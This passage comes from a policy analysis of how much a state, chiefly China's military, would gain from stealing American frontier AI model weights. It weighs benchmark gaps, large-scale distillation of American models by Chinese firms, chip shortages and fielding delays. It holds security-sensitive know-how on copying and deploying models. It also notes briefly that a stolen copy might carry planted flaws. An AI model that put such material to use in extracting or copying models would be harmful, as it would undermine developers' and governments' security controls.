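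The filtered training data also means that the PLA may have access to a better model than the public one. The 90.5 per cent figure suggests that Moonshot trained a version with the hacking material included. If the company still has that version, the Chinese government could ask for it. The PLA could also download the public model and fine-tune it on its own hacking material. Either way, the PLA would already have a model that scores higher than the public one's 81 per cent, so a stolen American model would add less.

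### Officials' estimates and the position in December 2026

American officials have usually estimated a longer lead than the leaderboards suggest. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, estimated six to nine months. Axios reported that before K3, American policymakers and AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months. These estimates are within the range of CAISI's results, but they are hard to check when the speaker does not name the models or the tests. Officials can also have reasons to overstate the lead, such as making export controls look effective, or to understate it, such as arguing for more spending or less regulation.

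Averages over several months are steadier than reactions to a single release. Epoch AI (2026) calculated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. The average gap on Epoch AI's general index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. The same gap in points can therefore correspond to four months or eight, because the best models do not improve at a steady rate.

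The most recent measurement is Raschka's, from 3 December 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the closed ones with 368. The lag was 93 days, counted from when a closed model, Fable 5.1, first reached K3.1 Pro's level. It had been 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared, and it will shrink suddenly when one does. Much of the disagreement between estimates of two and three months comes from measuring on different dates.

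The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A state that refused to use Chinese models would therefore have started about three months further behind than the PLA and gained more from the same theft.

Raschka found that several major open-weight models were two to six months behind when they came out. If that continues, an open-weight model will match Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, between January and May 2027. A state that stole Fable 5.2 in early December would have one to five months before it could download something as good, and it would spend part of that time putting the stolen model into use. It would probably have longer if it stole an unreleased model.

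The gap could also widen again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026), a late-November news analysis, raises the possibility that Chinese models will fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls, the immaturity of China's own chips and American action against distillation. This is a forecast rather than a test result, and K3.1 Pro was much less than nine months behind on the general index when it appeared.

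### No test of military performance

None of these tests measures how well a model does military work. The problems come from mathematics contests, science examinations, software repositories and hacking exercises. The attacks on simulated networks come closest to a military operation, but those networks have no active defenders, no penalty for triggering an alarm and a path to the target that was built in deliberately. UK AISI warns that its results don't support conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

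It is risky to guess from these scores how much a stolen model would help military planners, because the gap varies widely between tests. V4 Pro was 5 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on expert-level science and 34 points behind on PortBench, although both demand long and careful reasoning. Nobody has published evidence on which of the two tests planning an amphibious landing more closely resembles. A stolen GPT-5.5 would have been of little use to the planners if their work resembles the science test, but it might have helped them a great deal if their work resembles PortBench.

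The tests also use ordinary versions of the models, and UK AISI acknowledges that its method probably slightly underestimates what open-weight models can do. The PLA's baseline would be a Chinese model fine-tuned on the PLA's own manuals and intelligence reports. A fair comparison would require fine-tuning the stolen model in the same way.

A direct test would give both models the same staff exercise, in Chinese, with incomplete reports, false information planted by an opponent and a limited number of chips. Experienced officers would judge the plans without knowing which model helped write them. If either country's armed forces have run such a test, they have kept the results secret.

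## Distillation in 2026: copying a model without stealing its weights

Some of the ability that testers measured in Chinese models probably came from American ones. Chinese developers have trained their models on answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini, a method called distillation that does not require stealing weights. If distillation already gives a rival much of an American model's ability, stealing the weights would add only the rest.

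In the earlier example of 100 engineering tasks, the strong state's domestic model completed 74 and the stolen model 80. Suppose the domestic model would have completed only 60 if its developer had never trained it on American models' answers. Distillation then accounts for 14 tasks, and theft would add six. Analysts should not subtract the 14 again when estimating what theft would add, because the domestic model's score already includes them. But they need to estimate distillation's contribution to predict what would happen if American companies stopped the copying. Later Chinese models might then fall further behind, which would make a stolen model more valuable.

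### What a model's answers can teach

Distillation originally had a narrower meaning, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* In 2015, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described a way to train a "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to its possible outputs. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. After "the satellite image shows a", a teacher might give 60 per cent to "tank", 30 per cent to "truck" and 10 per cent to "tractor". Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity, added up over all possible tokens:

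loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Anyone with the teacher's weights can calculate all these probabilities. A paying customer usually receives only the word the model picked, and would have to ask many times to learn that "truck" was a close second. Lambert therefore describes today's practice as making synthetic data, where the developer collects text from a stronger model and trains a weaker one to predict it.

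A distilled model learns only what the questions bring out and what it has the capacity to absorb. Someone who steals the weights gets everything the original model can do, including abilities nobody thought to ask about, and can read any reasoning the developer hides from customers. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation is best understood as "transferring selected capabilities into a cheaper, locally controlled system".

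The student also needs to be a good model already. In 2023, a Stanford team spent $600 on a distillation experiment with an OpenAI model as the teacher and Meta's Llama, which had cost $82,000 to train, as the student. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) compares the two figures to illustrate how cheap distillation can be. But the $600 came on top of Llama's training cost, and it taught Llama to follow instructions rather than giving it all of the OpenAI model's knowledge.

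Distilling a model has two advantages over stealing its weights. The student model can be small enough to run on a drone, while a frontier model is too large, though a thief could also distill a smaller model from the stolen one. A distiller can also switch to a better teacher model whenever an American company releases one, while a stolen model stays as it was when it was taken.

### Military research with American answers

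In July 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents and found that researchers linked to the PLA used distillation widely. According to the article, which MyJoyOnline carried, Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters checked those and found about two dozen more cases. Cheung's own study, published in August, shares much of its evidence with the Reuters article.

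The most informative case comes from PLA Unit 96941. Reuters calls it a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, while Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* says it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles. The unit's researchers wanted a model that could summarise software code, but considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries, then used these to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside military networks. They reported no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision.

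If that result is right, a stolen copy of GPT-3.5 would have added almost nothing to the unit's ability to summarise code. The researchers could have run it on classified code, but by the time they published in 2025, they could have done that with a better open-weight model. The task was also narrow and GPT-3.5 was old, so the result is weak evidence of how well distillation copies a 2026 model's ability to plan or solve new problems.

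Two other papers used American models for work related to security:

- Researchers at Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, had OpenAI's InstructGPT write eight answers to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand. They said that training on the answers greatly improved their model's performance.
- Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a program that sorts text. They proposed it for monitoring social media and moderating content.

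Much of the other work had no reported American teacher. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that drones could analyse video when communications were cut. The Academy of Military Science did something similar with a target-recognition model for simulated operations at sea. Cheung found that most of the public-security research distilled Chinese models, including a project to run surveillance models inside street cameras. The figure of 80 documents is a poor measure of how much the PLA relies on American AI, because neither account gives the number that used an American teacher.

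Cheung estimates that Chinese journals publish work one to two years after researchers do it. The papers therefore mostly describe experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, and he treats them as the minimum that China can do now. This is reasonable, but because of the delay, the papers may also miss later failures.

A broader Reuters review in November found that Chinese organisations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The review drew on more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. PLA researchers have also started to worry about others copying their own models. In January, a team at the Army Engineering University proposed ways to stop outsiders from reconstructing a model's abilities from its answers.

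### The companies' disclosures and the agencies' warning

Three American developers described the copying in February 2026. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs. Google reported a growing number of attempts to extract abilities from Gemini. The most detailed account was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies:

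| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored subjects |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools by AI agents |

None of these abilities is specifically military, although a model that writes code and uses tools well is a better starting point for hacking. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

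The number of exchanges is a poor guide to what a student model learned, so DeepSeek's small total doesn't show that it learned little. DeepSeek had trained its six smaller versions of R1 on only about 800,000 examples. It also used Claude as a grader. In this method, the student writes its own answers, the teacher scores them against a list of criteria, and training reinforces the answers with high scores. This takes far less text from the teacher than imitating its answers would. It also makes distillation harder to distinguish from a company's own training, because the student produces the answers and takes only their scores from the teacher.

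In an advisory of 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", wording that does not accuse Beijing of directing them. They also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 left out the cost of distilled data, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

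The advisory is good evidence that the copying was widespread, since the agencies could match each company with the models it used, but it is weaker evidence of what the copying achieved. The agencies said Moonshot had used 18 American models for Kimi K2 and K3, including Anthropic's Fable 5. But Fable 5 was about five weeks old when Moonshot released K3, so its answers could have influenced only the last stage of K3's training. The list for DeepSeek includes Grok 4, which came out about six months after R1 and so could have helped only later versions.

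The agencies also linked the copying to military power, warning that better Chinese models strengthen China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. That is plausible, because the PLA already seeks models from several of the six companies, but the warning includes no estimate of how much stronger China's forces become.

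The agencies advised American companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. *The Next Web* points out that ordinary customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers. If this worked, student models would learn less from American models, but a thief with the weights would still get the unaltered answers, so theft would become more valuable.

### How much of China's progress it explains

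#### The case for a large share

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, argues that Chinese companies have talented researchers but too few chips. It says they stay close to the American frontier by obtaining restricted American chips through smuggling or foreign data centres, and by using American models without permission, both for distillation and as research assistants. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped both practices. Otherwise, Chinese models might be only a few months behind, or level.

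The 12-to-24-month figure combines chips and distillation, so it does not show distillation's share. If the lead rose from six months to 18, ten of the extra months might come from chips and two from stopping distillation, or the other way round. An 18-month lead would also make theft much more attractive. If a stolen model took four months to field, the thief's advantage would grow from two months to 14.

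Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells access to models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones and action against distillation would protect its revenue. That does not make its evidence false, and it is well placed to know who questioned Claude and about what. But it can't observe how much the Chinese models improved as a result. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert criticises Anthropic's framing of distillation, which he calls "clever" because it accepts the practice in general while explaining how a few people can use it illicitly.

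Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that Chinese companies lack the computing power for the trial and error needed to discover frontier abilities themselves. He writes that the United States controls roughly three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing and China 15 per cent. He concedes that distillation's contribution is hard to measure, but he considers other explanations for China's catch-up insufficient and finds it "highly likely" that distillation accounts for a significant part of it.

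This is an argument by elimination, and there are many other explanations to rule out. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) adds smuggled chips, purchased training exercises, espionage, researchers returning from abroad and the use of American models as assistants. It calls distillation's influence "plausibly significant" and singles it out partly because it is easier to fix. Epoch AI supports part of Elbaum's premise, since it doubts that laboratories short of computing power discover new methods faster than those with plenty. But a laboratory can also copy a method from a published paper without querying the original model.

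Elbaum worries that the Pentagon builds its systems on commercial models, which rivals may copy before American forces finish deploying them. He proposes that the government pay developers to give the armed forces a period of exclusive access before a public release. This would delay distillers, who could not query the model until its release, but not a thief who stole the weights during that period.

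Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* uses the military danger to justify sanctions. It proposes three stages: export restrictions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, then penalties for individuals and for the services that helped them, then a freeze on the companies' dealings with Americans. As evidence of the danger, it cites the PLA's existing purchases of systems built on DeepSeek's models and Chinese policy that encourages civilian companies to support the armed forces. This is good reason to expect that copied abilities reach the PLA, but it does not establish how large those abilities are. The article acknowledges that the gain from a distillation campaign is difficult to measure from outside.

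#### The case for a smaller share

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) disputes that Chinese progress would slow substantially without American models. It accepts that training on American models' answers is an efficient way to give a new model its first reasoning skills, but holds that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to distillation would set some companies back temporarily. Independent laboratories would suffer most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. If so, the PLA would see a greater effect on DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax than on Alibaba's Qwen.

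Chinese developers' research supports this view to some extent. DeepSeek's R1 experiment improved a model's mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer had checked, so that stage did not need a teacher model. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), K3.1 Pro probably uses the same base model as K3, and Moonshot attributes its gains to much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of types of task. These are the companies' own accounts, and neither rules out that the starting model had learned from answers from American models or that an American model graded some of the later answers.

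American models are also no longer the only good teachers. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects developers to make more use of strong open-weight models as teachers, because these models are easier to modify and don't require access to Claude or GPT. Cutting off access to American models in 2026 would therefore probably do less damage than in 2024, when good open-weight teachers were scarcer.

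When a Chinese model identifies itself as American, that is evidence of copying but not proof. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 to say that OpenAI had created it. Cheung takes this as confirmation that developers had distilled American models. They may have, but the models could also have picked up such statements from the internet, which contains a great deal of text written by ChatGPT and Claude.

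#### The Chinese replies

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. In September, an embassy spokesman described the agencies' advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Chinese officials have also accused Washington of "hegemonism" and said that American companies do the same. Moonshot denied building K3 through distillation and credited its own innovations. None of the six companies named in September responded to reporters.

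The point about American conduct has some force. American developers trained their models on internet text, not always with permission. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that some now build products on Chinese open-weight models. *Just Security* answers that the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts and that the national security interest does not depend on how well American companies have behaved. Neither argument changes how much the Chinese models gained.

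Public evidence shows that Chinese developers distilled American models on a large scale, but not that most of their progress depended on it. Cheung, who has documented the military side most thoroughly, calls distillation important but "not decisive". That is probably the best-supported view, although the companies that could measure the effect directly have strong reasons not to publish the results.

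### Abilities that the teacher withholds

American companies block some requests, including those for advanced help with hacking. A student model might therefore learn a teacher model's general skills but miss the abilities that the companies withhold from customers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain K3's results in July 2026. K3 came close to the leading American models on general benchmarks but scored 32 per cent on the hacking test ExploitBench, where they averaged 76 per cent.

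The testing method fits this explanation. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safety filters, so they measured abilities that Moonshot could not easily have drawn out through ordinary access. If the explanation is right, theft's advantage over distillation remains largest in the dangerous subjects that developers block most carefully.

Other evidence suggests a simpler explanation, that Chinese models fall behind on certain kinds of difficult problem whether or not American companies restrict help with those problems. K3 also trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in mathematics, which nobody withholds. In CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 5.2 times V4 Pro's on hacking puzzles, 4.5 times on rewriting programs and 4.4 times on abstract reasoning. American companies have no reason to block the last two subjects, yet the gaps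 were nearly as large. On expert-level science, the ratio was only 1.3. The comparison is imperfect, because companies may block hacking puzzles less strictly than attacks on real software.

K3.1 Pro is a stronger reason for doubt. According to Constantin, the model scored 90.5 per cent before Moonshot removed hacking material from its training data. K3 had scored 32 per cent about three months earlier, on what was probably the same test. If American filters were keeping hacking answers from Moonshot, the company must have developed most of the model's hacking ability in some other way. Hacking suits reinforcement learning, because a computer can check automatically whether an attack has worked. A rival denied those answers could therefore develop the ability itself fairly quickly, without distilling an American model or stealing its weights.

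The explanation may hold better for subjects where a computer cannot check the answer. For example, it takes a physical experiment to find out whether a new material survives the heat inside a missile engine. If an American model were good at predicting such results and its developer blocked questions about them, a rival would find it hard to train its own model to do the same, and stealing the weights might save years of experiments. Nobody has published a comparison of American and Chinese models on such work.

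How the developer withholds an ability also matters. A thief can run the stolen weights without the developer's filter. But if the developer removed the relevant material from the training data, as Moonshot did, the weights may contain little of the ability, and the thief would have to train it back in.

The clearest advantage of theft over distillation is access to models that the public cannot use. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself. A rival without access could not have collected its answers on any subject. Anyone who stole the weights would have had the whole model months before a distiller could train on the answers of its public successors.

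## What it takes to run and field a stolen model

Having the whole model months early helps a thief only if they can run it and get it to the people who need it. Running it takes chips, power and software. Putting it into military service takes engineers, testing and time, and the baseline improves in the meantime.

### The cost of each answer

In the 2024 interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo argued that running a model costs almost nothing compared with training it. He called the computing, which cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, "negligible". A thief would also need the architecture and some skill in machine learning, but he thought these were small obstacles compared with producing the weights.

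A year later, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord came close to the opposite view in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He considers what would follow if developers improved their products mainly through inference-time scaling, letting models compute for longer on each question, while the weights stayed at about the level of GPT-4. Stealing the weights would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-class model, which was falling about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay for the long computation behind every answer, which would be most of the total cost for anyone using the model as widely as people use the leading ones.

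Ord offers a rule of thumb for the trade-off, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, a model that gets 100 times as much computation per question performs like one trained with about 25 times as much.

The argument depends on where developers use the extra computation. They can also use it during training, by having a model work at length on many problems and then training on the best results. Ord discusses this possibility separately and finds its effects harder to predict. A thief would not have to repeat the computation used in training, because its benefits are already in the stolen file.

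The models of 2026 use both methods. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, which introduces Ord's later essays, summarises one as showing that most recent gains in reasoning come from using more computation each time a model runs. Moonshot, however, credits the gains in Kimi K3.1 Pro to much more reinforcement learning, which changes the weights.

Prices suggest that Nevo was right about the cost of a token but that models now use far more tokens. At his upper figure for that cost, a 1,000-word answer cost less than a cent. One attempt at the British institute's simulated network attack used 100 million tokens and cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, more than 10,000 times as much as that answer. That is still cheap for a state. A human expert would take about 20 hours to carry out the attack and cost $2,400 at $120 an hour, so the model would cost less even if it succeeded only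 once in 28 attempts.

The cost of running a model may rise steeply as tasks approach the limit of what it can do. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord divided the cost of completing a task by the hours a skilled person would need. For GPT-5 he got about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. He found "moderate evidence" that the hourly cost of the best agents was rising exponentially, but warned that he had few models to compare and that his prices for OpenAI's models were estimates. His method may also overstate the cost, because he divided the budget a model needs for its best overall result, which has to cover the longest tasks it ever solves, by the length of task it solves half the time.

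Nevo's view therefore still applies to a small team with a few important problems, while Ord's applies to an army that wants to use the model everywhere. If 100,000 staff each ran one $85 task a day, this would cost about $3.1 billion a year at developers' prices, far more than the hundreds of millions of dollars Nevo thought a thief would save. But a domestic model would also cost money to run, so only the difference in running costs offsets the savings from theft.

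### China's supply of chips

A state can raise $3 billion more easily than it can get the chips. RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year and argued that this would matter less than many people feared. It compared AI systems to "virtual employees". A country with more chips can run more of them, in drug discovery, logistics or AI research, even if its rival's model is just as good.

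The commentary puts the American advantage in computing capacity at roughly ten times, but its chart gives the United States 77 per cent of capacity and China 12 per cent, a ratio of about six. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimated a ratio of five for advanced AI chips in 2024.

More recent figures are narrower in scope. Epoch AI's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compared the two companies' production. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the power, and from that the number of chips, at a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among China's largest. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) added up the capacity of data centres of all kinds.

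| Measure | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing capacity, 2025 (RAND) | 12% | 77% | 6 |
| Share of advanced AI chips, 2024 (AI Futures Project) | 15% | 75% | 5 |
| Computing power of new chips, 2026 (Somala and Bye) | Huawei | Nvidia | 25 |
| One of China's largest AI sites against the world's largest, 2026 (Cottier and Bye) | Horinger | Colossus 2 | 14 |
| Data-centre capacity, end of 2026 (Everlyn and colleagues) | 24 GW | 56 GW | 2.3 |

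China's gap with the United States is smallest in buildings and electricity and largest in new chips, so running a stolen model would compete with other uses for chips. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 to Nvidia's six million, and that Huawei's flagship chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Their estimate that Nvidia will produce 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei overstates the gap between the countries, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and China also uses other suppliers. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia still had 34 per cent of China's market for data-centre AI chips and Huawei had 28 per cent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

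China's access to advanced chips got worse in November. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 17 November that it was halting sales to China. Two days later, a new American rule began to require licences for data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries that host advanced chips for Chinese users. The PLA would probably never have put a stolen model in a rented foreign data centre, where its owner might learn of it. But the rule will push companies such as Moonshot, which did most of its Nvidia computing abroad, to look for chips at home. In September, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei already could not meet Chinese demand and had shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad.

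A few copies of a stolen model would need very little of this supply. If the weights take up two terabytes, 25 of Nvidia's H100 chips have enough memory to hold them, and perhaps 32 would leave enough spare memory to run the model. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. One per cent of the central estimate would run about 25 copies, each able to handle several requests at once, which is plenty for a hacking unit or a design bureau.

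RAND makes a similar point about training, comparing chips to production lines in a factory. A company with few lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many products or sell them everywhere. Beijing could also give military work priority over chatbots.

Using a stolen model widely is harder. A company that trains a frontier model already owns or rents a vast number of chips, and can use them to run the model when training ends. Ord cites Amodei's estimate that such a company could run millions of copies. A thief who skips the training never assembles those chips. The lack of chips matters most for AI research, where Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project both expect computing power to determine how much a country gains from a stolen model.

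### How soon the model would be useful

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sharply distinguish stealing weights from stealing research methods. Stolen weights give the thief "immediate, deployable capability" without further research, while a stolen method gives a "generative advantage" because the thief can apply it to one model after another and adapt it to its own equipment.

Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that had stolen the technique before researchers published it would not have had a model to use, but it could have made every language model it trained afterwards more useful. So they consider some methods more valuable than any single model. But a method is useful only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, so they expect its value to vary more from thief to thief than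 a model's.

The distinction is sound for the long term, but "immediate" is too strong for a military user. The report lists many techniques for running models as separate know-how. One is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory. Others are part of the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through a long task. A thief who took only the weights might lack both, and the model would then cost more to run and do worse at the long tasks that make it worth stealing.

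Free programs for running large models would supply part of the missing software, although engineers might have to rewrite them for an unfamiliar architecture. How long that would take depends partly on what else the thief took. A thief who copied the developer's code along with the weights might have the model answering questions within days.

#### Chinese chips

Converting the model to Huawei's chips would probably take longer. According to RAND's 2025 commentary, Chinese alternatives don't match Nvidia's software and networking, and replacing 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. That many chips would use more electricity, and dividing the work among them would be harder.

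Nvidia and Huawei also connect their chips differently. Nvidia joins 72 chips in a rack so that each can communicate with any other at full speed. Huawei plans to make up for weaker chips by connecting 8,192 of them, but distant chips exchange data more slowly than neighbouring ones. Engineers would have to change how a model designed for Nvidia's system is divided among chips to suit Huawei's, or accept slower answers.

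Chinese developers adapt their models to domestic chips before the PLA receives them. DeepSeek, for example, optimised V4 to run on Huawei's chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction (Council on Foreign Relations, *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, 2026). The thief's own engineers would have to adapt a stolen model.

A small team could save time by keeping the model on Nvidia chips, as the PLA laboratory that asked for 16 H100s presumably intended to do with its Chinese models. It could also use the stolen model to write the software for Huawei's chips, since a model good enough at programming to be worth stealing would be well suited to that job.

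#### Vetting and integration

Testing the model for planted flaws would also take time. The developer might have noticed the theft and let the thief take an altered copy, or might have trained flaws into the original. A design bureau that checks every result in a simulator could accept the risk of planted flaws sooner than a headquarters choosing targets could.

Connecting the model to military networks may be the easier part, since the PLA has already requested systems that can work with four Chinese model families, and adding a fifth would be a modest technical change. When estimating how much longer a stolen model would take to field than a domestic one, analysts should include the delay from secrecy, which would keep out many of the contractors who adapt DeepSeek for the PLA. Officers would need training and data for either model, so that time should not be included.

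Nobody has published a measurement of how much longer a stolen model takes to field than a domestic one. The delay could be a few weeks for a team of specialists with Nvidia chips and much longer for a system used across the PLA. If the thief had to buy Huawei chips, delivery and installation alone might take about four months, the lag that Cottier and Bye assume between a chip's sale and its use.

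### When an adequate model is enough

Michael Horowitz, a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who assessed DeepSeek V4 in April 2026, thinks the competition to put AI to use matters more than the competition to build the best model. He argues that countries turn AI into power through "good-enough solutions that can be deployed quickly and at scale", and through organisations that adapt to using them. V4 trailed the leading American models, but anyone could download it, and by his account its price was at most a quarter of its American competitors'.

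If this argument holds for the PLA, theft would often be a distraction. In the earlier example of 100 engineering tasks, the stolen model completed 80 per cent and the domestic model 74 per cent. Suppose the army has enough chips for 1,000 attempts a day with the stolen model or 4,000 with the domestic model, which needs a quarter of the computing power per attempt. The stolen model would complete 800 tasks a day and the domestic model 2,960. The army would do better with the domestic model if it has thousands of tasks waiting and most of them are within that model's ability.

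Neither condition holds for every military job. Solutions to 2,960 easier problems don't help a missile designer who has one unsolved problem. Also, Horowitz writes mainly about whole economies and governments, and mentions military power only in passing.

His colleague Chris McGuire gives a reason to doubt that V4 met the standard of quick, large-scale use. DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers, and even a free model can spread only as far as the available hardware allows. The PLA could probably get chips ahead of ordinary customers, in which case Horowitz's argument would still apply to its translation, paperwork and routine programming.

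### How long the advantage would last

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses three quantities, all in months:

- *g* is how far domestic models trail the American models that developers have released.
- *u* is how long before its public release the thief obtains the model.
- *e* is how much longer the stolen model takes to field than a domestic one.

The useful window, in which the PLA has an ability that it could not yet have had from a domestic model, is then:

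window = g + u − e

With *g* = 8, *u* = 3 and *e* = 4, the window is seven months. The eight-month value for *g* is CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the values for *u* and *e* are assumptions.

A timeline shows why the formula works. Suppose a domestic model takes six months to field, so the stolen one takes ten. The thief takes the model in month 0, and the American developer releases it in month 3. PLA units start using the stolen copy in month 10. Chinese developers match the model in month 11, eight months after its release, and units start using the domestic equivalent in month 17. The advantage therefore lasts seven months. Ordinary fielding delays both models by six months, so it doesn't appear in the formula.

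The result changes a great deal with modest changes in the inputs:

| Case | g | u | e | Window in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Fast fielding | 8 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Slow fielding | 8 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Very slow fielding | 8 | 3 | 12 | None |
| Model already released | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Smaller gap, unreleased model | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Smaller gap, released model | 3 | 0 | 4 | None |

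The smaller gap is close to Raschka's measurement in December 2026. If it is the right one for the task, stealing a released model would be pointless unless the thief could field it in less than three extra months. Parekh describes internal discussions in which DeepSeek researchers thought the gap could widen to nine months if American companies shut off distillation completely. That would add a month to the starting case.

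The window also does not show whether the thief would be ahead of the United States. In the timeline, PLA units start using the stolen model seven months after its public release. American forces would have it first if they fielded it within those seven months.

#### Repeated theft

A thief that could steal again might keep its advantage without a break. If it steals a second, better model six months after the first, units can use the new one from month 16, a month before the first loses its advantage. With one theft a year, the PLA would have an advantage for seven months out of every 12.

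Practice should make later thefts more useful, because engineers could reuse their conversion software and tests. If *e* fell from four months to two, the window would grow to nine months. But the owner may respond by improving security. If the thief could then get later models only on the day of their release, *u* would fall to zero and the window would shrink to six months, even with the faster fielding.

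#### Too few chips

A shortage of chips can reduce the number of tasks a stolen model does or the quality of its work. If the PLA has chips for only a quarter of the work it planned, the model will do as many tasks in seven months as it would have done in one and three-quarter months with enough chips.

Ord's rule gives a rough estimate of the effect on quality. If the thief can give the stolen model only a tenth of the computation per task that its developer would, while the domestic model gets its full amount, the stolen model loses 0.7 orders of magnitude of effective computing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that training computation has grown about fivefold a year and that better algorithms have added a further threefold gain each year. Together these multiply effective computing by about 15 a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, so a loss of 0.7 equals about seven months of progress.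 Domestic models would match the stolen model that much sooner, and the window in the starting case would disappear.

Halving the computation would shorten the window by only about two months, to five. If the thief had to ration the domestic model just as severely, the two losses would roughly cancel. These figures are based on past growth rates and on a rule that Ord warns against relying on too heavily. He expects extra computation to help most with long, methodical problems whose answers can be checked, so a shortage would do less harm on tasks that need a quick judgment.

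#### What eight months are worth

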